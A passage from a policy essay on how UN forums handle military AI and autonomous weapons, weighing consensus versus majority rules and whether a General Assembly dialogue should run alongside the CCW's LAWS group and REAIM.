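Participants in Reitmann's workshop argued that consensus should mean a fair process in which every state can make its views heard and the outcome reflects them, not unanimity on every point. The space experts' reservation of 2024 came close to this. The same approach would suit a dialogue that is not meant to write law, although a state can still object to the report itself.

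The cyber and space disputes also suggest a mixed rule, under which states would decide the agenda, observers and officers by majority vote and adopt recommendations by consensus. This could have saved the space talks much of the time they lost in 2025. Russia would resist the majority votes, since it insisted on consensus even for the facilitators of the cyber groups. Some supporters of binding rules would object to the consensus requirement, because one state could still block any recommendation.

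### When a second track is worth keeping

Moving an issue into a single forum can block progress on it. In June, Russia proposed that the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to every member state and works by consensus, take over the subject of military AI. Earlier in the year, the United States had opposed putting emerging technologies on the Commission's agenda, so the Commission could meet only informally to discuss its working methods. Russia's proposal, which Just Security calls perhaps mischievous, would have moved the discussion into a single body where talks might never have begun.

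None of the three tracks can easily replace the other two. Russia takes part in the UN talks but is not invited to REAIM, while the United States avoids the UN talks but has not rejected REAIM in the same way. Both belong to the CCW, where each can block a result. Merging the tracks would therefore either lose one of these powers or extend the CCW's veto to the whole subject. Just Security recommends an open-ended group as a "center of gravity" for the other forums, and accepts that no way of bringing them all together will ever be perfect.

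The case for overlap is strongest when one or two governments keep blocking a result that most of the others want. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions were in that position in the CCW before they negotiated treaties elsewhere. Slow progress alone is a weaker reason, because the cyber OEWG looked slow until its final week. A second forum gives governments a reason to refuse compromises in the first, and it may produce rules without the states that matter most, as happened with the landmine treaty, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

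Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can reduce these risks by waiting until the LAWS mandate ends before they open rival negotiations. Until then, the dialogue can work on decision-support systems, police use and armed groups, which the LAWS group largely leaves aside. It could begin with information exchanges, one of the voluntary measures participants discussed in June. The dialogue's work on these other subjects will be useful even if the CCW succeeds, and if the CCW fails in 2028, the Assembly would have a forum whose delegates already know the subject.
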